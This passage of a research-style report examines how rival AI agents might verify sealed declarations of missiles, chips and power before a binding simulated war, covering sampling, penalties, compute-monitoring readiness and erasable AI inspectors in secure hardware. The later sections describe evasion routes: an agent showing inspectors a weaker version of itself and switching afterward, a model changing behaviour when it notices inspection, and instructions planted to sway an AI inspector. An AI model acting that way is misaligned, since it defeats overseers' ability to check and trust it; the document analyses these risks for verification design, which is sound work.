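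Petrie and Aarne wanted the system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. But they estimate that building it into all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. Adding security processors to existing chips, perhaps by replacing their network cards, would be faster, but the processors might be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

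*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms. The readiness of the monitoring methods depends on the host's cooperation and on how precise the measurement has to be.

| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now |
| Software that recognizes AI training from usage data | Usable now if the operator cooperates; needs more engineering if it does not |
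| Power monitoring that detects heavy computing | Usable now |
| Power monitoring that identifies AI work with the help of other signals | Needs more engineering |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Needs more engineering and coordination |
| Secure counters inside chips that record how much they compute | Needs research and development |

Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for treaties, such as secure counters and proofs of how a model was trained, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If the companies had started in April 2026, enough chips would have the counters between late 2031 and early 2034.

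## A worked design: from declarations to the simulator's inputs

Nobody has built a system that takes two rivals from sealed declarations to a binding simulated war. But researchers have tested many of the necessary parts separately, and we can work out how they might fit together.

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, each control a military force. Each declares its missiles, AI chips and power supply. A has 100 missiles but declares 120. It also declares 2 million H100-equivalents and 2,400 megawatts. The chip and power figures can be checked against each other, because 2 million H100-equivalents need about 2,000 megawatts. An agent that claims chips it doesn't have must therefore also explain where their power would come from.

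### From sealed lists to a verdict

The procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. The agents agree on the simulator's program and on the facts that every entry must contain, such as an item's location, condition and tag number.
2. Each agent puts its entries into a Merkle tree and hands over the root. Neither opens an entry until it has the other's root.
3. The agents choose a sample together. Each commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which entries the inspectors will check.
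4. Both agents stop all movement at their declared sites, and inspectors arrive at every site at the same time. All the declared chips work on timed challenges at once.
5. The inspectors read the tag on each item in the sample, and the agent opens the matching entry. With 120 entries, this takes seven hashes per item.
6. The simulator loads both full lists, recalculates the roots and stops if either differs from the root that the agent handed over.
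7. Inspectors check the seals and a new random sample. The verdict then becomes binding.

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes the same order for monitoring data centers in the working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. The host first commits to a record of everything, and the inspector later challenges random parts of it.

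Each entry has to name its owner, because otherwise B could submit a copy of A's root and then repeat A's entries as A opened them. A refusal to reveal a random number has to count as a failed inspection, because an agent that dislikes a draw might refuse. Inspectors have to visit the bases at the same time, because otherwise A could drive 20 missiles from one base to another between visits and change their tags. Missiles borrowed from an ally would pass even a simultaneous visit, much as borrowed coins can pass a proof of reserves. A sealed history for each missile, like the warhead passport, would make late additions easier to notice.

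The recheck has to come before either agent learns the verdict. Otherwise, the loser could move a few missiles, fail its own recheck and claim the result was void. A failed recheck should also count against the agent that caused it. The second sample also makes detection more likely. If 20 of 120 entries are false, one sample of 18 misses all of them about 2.8 percent of the time, and two independent samples both miss them less than 0.1 percent of the time.

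A clean sample only limits how many entries on the list could be false. If inspectors check 18 of 120 missiles and find nothing wrong, they can say with 95 percent confidence that no more than 17 are false. Checking 60 would lower that limit to four. Larger collections need proportionally smaller samples. By Cankaya's figures, 300 clean checks limit false entries to about 1 percent however many chips there are, though 1 percent of 2 million H100-equivalents is 20,000.

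Each agent would also want the simulator to run on a computer it trusts. For audits of AI data centers, Cankaya suggests using at least three computers from different suppliers, in a room with no outside connection. Each side trusts one of them, and a third party trusts another. A result leaves the room only if all the computers agree. In a simulated war, the computers would have to use the same random numbers so that those working correctly produced identical verdicts. A computer that had been tampered with could still leak one bit of information by producing a different verdict, so the agents would have to limit the number of failed runs. If all the computers ran a simulator with the same error, they would produce the same wrong verdict.

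### How far a false input moves the verdict

A real simulator would be far more detailed, but a simple formula shows how an error in an input affects the verdict. If A and B now stand for the strengths of the two agents, agent A wins with probability

A^m/(A^m + B^m)

Economists call this a Tullock contest, which *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) describes as widely studied. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls the exponent m a technology parameter. When m is small, the weaker side wins fairly often, and when m is large, a small advantage is almost decisive. Only the ratio of strengths matters, so 120 against 100 gives the same result as 1,200 against 1,000.

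As *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) explains, the economist Skaperdas derived a broader family of such formulas from a few conditions, including that a side's chances depend on its resources and not on its name. These conditions make the formula reasonable, but they do not show that real wars follow it or what m should be.

Suppose agents A and B each have a true strength of 100, so each should win half the time, but A claims 120. A war would cost B 10 percent of the value in dispute. If the verdict gives A no more than 60 percent of that value, B does at least as well by accepting it as by fighting.

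| m | A's predicted share if it claims 120 | Largest claim at which B loses nothing by accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5 percent | 150 |
| 2 | 59.0 percent | 122 |
| 4 | 67.5 percent | 110 |

When m is 1 or 2, B loses part of its share to the lie but still does no worse than it would in a war. When m is 4, B would have done better to fight. The parties therefore need more accurate inputs for wars in which small advantages are decisive.

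The error is smaller if the false input is only part of an agent's strength. If missiles make up a third of A's strength, declaring 20 percent too many raises its total to about 107. Its predicted share is then 51.6 percent when m is 1 and 53.2 percent when m is 2.

### The penalty that makes a lie unprofitable

Let g be what A gains from an undetected lie, d the chance that inspectors detect it and F the penalty, with g and F measured as fractions of the value in dispute. If a caught agent receives its honest share minus the penalty, lying does not pay when

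d × F ≥ (1 − d) × g, or F ≥ g(1 − d)/d

With 20 false missiles among 120 and a sample of 18, d is about 97 percent. If missiles are A's only strength, g is 4.5 percent when m is 1, and a penalty of 0.13 percent is enough. When m is 2, g is 9 percent and the penalty has to be 0.26 percent.

Smaller lies take larger penalties to deter because, as a lie shrinks, the odds that it escapes detection rise faster than the gain from it falls. The table assumes that A has 100 real missiles and that inspectors check 18 of those it declares.

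| False missiles added | Chance of detection | Necessary penalty, m = 1 | Necessary penalty, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 percent | 1.1 percent | 2.3 percent |
| 5 | 62 percent | 0.8 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 10 | 85 percent | 0.4 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 20 | 97 percent | 0.13 percent | 0.26 percent |

A penalty of 2.5 percent would therefore deter all these lies. The agents could probably enforce it without outside help. If A would also lose 10 percent of the value in dispute by going to war, it expects 40 percent from fighting and would rather accept 47.5 percent.

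These figures assume that inspectors recognize every fake they examine. In the 1967 American exercise, inspectors who saw only the outside of a weapon caught 3 percent of fakes. At that rate, the penalty for 20 false missiles would have to be nearly half the value in dispute when m is 1, and over 90 percent when m is 2. A would rather fight than pay that much, so it would have to hand over a deposit before the inspection.

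Inspectors also sometimes reject real weapons. The 1967 inspectors who used X-rays did so 5 percent of the time. At that rate, an honest agent that presented 18 missiles would have a 60 percent chance of at least one false accusation. The agents could require a missile to fail two independent examinations before treating it as fake, which would reduce that chance to about 4 percent. But since X-rays caught only 62 percent of fakes, the chance of detecting 20 false missiles would fall from about 87 to 70 percent. Deterring even one fake would then take a penalty of 3.4 percent when m is 1 and 6.8 percent when m is 2. The agents could still enforce either penalty, though a host that used only its best fakes would be harder to catch.

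Cankaya describes the same dilemma for data centers. If a host can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, the threat of detection no longer deters cheating, but if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating, the agreement soon collapses. One reader of the draft objected that a cheater could hide among the false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore them. Another pointed out that deterrence works only on an agent that cares what happens after it is caught, and some AI systems may not. A deposit helps with such a system only if the system would care about losing it.

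### Which inputs an agent can prove

| Claim | What an agent can prove | What remains an estimate | What the simulator could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Sampled items are at the declared sites and carry the right tags | The number of false entries outside the sample | The lowest count consistent with the sample |
| Quality | A warhead matches the template; a chip works at the declared speed | Whether the template is real; how well thousands of chips work together | Measured performance |
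| Readiness | Chips are running and generators are supplying power during the test | Whether missiles would launch; whether fuel and power would last through a war | A failure rate from past tests |
| Software skill | A committed AI model earned a certain score | How much that score matters in war; what the model could do at its best | A minimum level of skill |
| Secret methods | A hidden input breaks a particular program | Whether it would work on the rival's current systems | A probability, or the verdict of a trusted inspector |
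| Hidden reserves | That specific items exist, if the agent reveals them | How much else it is hiding | A range, up to the most it could be hiding |

It is easy to mistake figures on a specification sheet for quality and readiness. Li and colleagues distinguish a chip's nominal capacity from what it can deliver given heat, faults, other work and slow connections between chips. On one server with eight H100s, the efficiency of a common communication step ranged from 87 to 93 percent, depending on the amount of data. Power figures can also mislead. Ten servers at one of the team's sites drew about 54.5 kilowatts from a supply designed for 180, more than three times the measured use.

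An agent can hide software capabilities without having to hide a physical facility. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ways to evade inspections of AI developers, including concealing code and doing the work in an organization that has not registered as a developer. The simulator should therefore treat a proven test score as the agent's minimum capability and allow separately for stronger models that the agent may not have declared.

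#### How uncertainty affects the settlement

Suppose inspectors confirm a strength of 100 for each agent. A could be hiding up to 10 more, and B, which allowed fewer visits, could be hiding up to 30 more. A's chance of winning is lowest if only B has a hidden reserve and highest if only A has one. A war would still cost each agent 10 percent of the value in dispute.

| m | A's possible chance of winning | Shares for A that both agents would accept whatever the truth |
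|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 to 52.4 percent | 42.4 to 53.5 percent |
| 2 | 37.2 to 54.8 percent | 44.8 to 47.2 percent |
| 3 | 31.3 to 57.1 percent | None |

Without hidden reserves, the simulator would put A's chance of winning at 50 percent, and both agents would accept any share for A from 40 to 60 percent. Uncertainty about the reserves turns that figure into a range, so fewer settlements are certain to satisfy both agents. Such a settlement exists only if the range is no wider than the two agents' combined costs of war, which are 20 percent here. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) studies the related question of when a government can offer a transfer that guarantees peace despite uncertainty about relative military strength.

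A simulator that counted only confirmed strength would give each agent 50 percent. When m is 1, both agents would accept that split regardless of what they were hiding. When m is 2, if B had 30 in reserve, it would expect about 53 percent from fighting, after its losses, and would reject the verdict. B could ask for a larger share by revealing the reserve, unless the reserve was useful only while secret.

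### An AI inspector that forgets

Proving that a secret method exists warns the rival to look for it. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) suggest using inspectors that forget what they have seen. In their example, each country sends a general to the other's military base. The generals examine all the weapons, negotiate the result of the war and take a pill that erases what they learned. Neither country can then use the other's secrets in an attack.

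No such pill exists for people, but an AI inspector could run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents the owner cannot read. The environment can use attestation to show which program it is running. The inspector would examine both sides' secrets, output only a verdict and be erased. Schlegel and Sun describe the military example in words and do not solve a model of it.

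*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models a similar arrangement for selling an invention. An inventor has to show an idea to an investor, who could then use it without paying. In the model, both send AI agents into secure hardware to bargain. If the agents reach a deal, the hardware releases the idea and the payment; otherwise, it deletes the session. Suppose the idea is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. Without secure hardware, the inventor keeps the idea secret and gets 40. With the hardware, the inventor reveals everything and the agents split the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30.

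An inspector with full access can also notice things nobody thought to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who gets proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, expects a forklift, and receives an elephant. A rival that asks only for proofs about aircraft may never learn of a fuel shortage.

The agents can also limit the damage from a mistaken inspector. In the investment model, the buyer sets a maximum price and the seller's agent rejects low offers. In a simulated war, the two sides could agree beforehand to disregard any verdict that gave A less than 40 or more than 60 percent. This would protect both from a badly wrong verdict, but a side with a decisive secret would have less reason to take part.

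#### What the verdict gives away

The verdict can reveal secrets even after the inspector is erased. If B expected an even split and the verdict gives A 70 percent, B will suspect that A has a secret weapon. A verdict in whole percentages has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits of information.

The agents would have to limit the number of questions as well as the possible answers, because each answer can reveal more information. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that runs in secure hardware and keeps its memory for only one interaction. According to Cankaya's summary, the auditor can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer therefore carries at most two bits, but 100 answers could carry 200 bits, enough for about 40 letters of text.

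Models that write longer answers are harder to control. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose using capable AI models as trusted third parties for tasks too complex for cryptography. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built such a system and found that secure hardware is not enough, because the model can repeat its secrets in its answers. They trained the model to resist this and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. They report negligible leakage in three applications, none of them military.

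#### What both sides have to trust

The agents have to trust the hardware. Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, and they do not address side channels, which are indirect clues, such as timing, that reveal what a chip is doing. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that researchers have demonstrated several attacks that use side channels. Rival states may not trust any manufacturer, and the same distrust has held back information barriers for warhead inspections.

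Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing a secret among hardware from several providers, so that a thief would need more than one of them to cooperate. But they find this protects a secret only up to a certain value. A secret that could decide a war might be worth more than any penalty the providers would face for stealing it.

Both sides also need evidence that the inspector is gone. Cankaya describes a way to wipe a computer without trusting its delete command. The other side fills all its memory with random data and then runs a timed memory test. A computer that passes has no room left for anything else. Wiping a group of AI servers would take tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their drives. Experiments are at an early stage, and the method cannot detect a copy moved off the computer before the wipe.

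The inspector's judgment is another weak point. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that people can check every byte of code, unlike a human inspector. It describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran mutually inspected code on private data from several organizations. But nobody can predict everything an AI model will do by reading its weights. The side that trained the inspector might have hidden a bias in it, or a host might plant instructions in its files to sway the verdict. Scher and Thiergart think an AI evaluator that both sides trusted would be very useful, but only if AI technology develops favorably.

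AI agents may also fail to recognize when it is safe to reveal a secret. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models act as sellers of an invention and scored from 0 to 1 how much each disclosed.

| What the researchers told the model | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in secure hardware | 0.303 |
| It was in secure hardware | 0.445 |
| It was in secure hardware, and the attestation succeeded | 0.468 |
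| It was in secure hardware, but the attestation failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation than when they were only told the environment was secure. A successful attestation led seven to disclose more and three to disclose less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. An agent that discloses nothing in a secure environment gains nothing from its security. The models never ran in secure hardware, though, and newer ones may behave differently.

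#### Whether the evidence is real

A human general can walk through a base, but an AI inspector sees only what cameras, detectors and files supply. If the host controls these sources, it can show the inspector missiles that do not exist. The inspector would therefore still need random samples, tags and trusted templates.

The same problem applies to an agent's own code. A could show the inspector a weak or peaceful version of itself and keep using another. The inspected version might also notice the inspection and change its behavior.

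Replaying randomly chosen work from a record of a data center's traffic is a partial answer, because undeclared weights would usually give different outputs. Cankaya reports exact replay of a 4-billion-parameter model. A reader of the draft objected that exact replay would be much harder for training, and Cankaya suggests auditing finished models until training can be replayed exactly.

Replay covers only the computers that inspectors monitor, and the draft does not address undeclared data centers. An agent could also pass every check and then switch to a different version of itself the day after the verdict, so the checks would have to continue for as long as the settlement depended on the agent's behavior.
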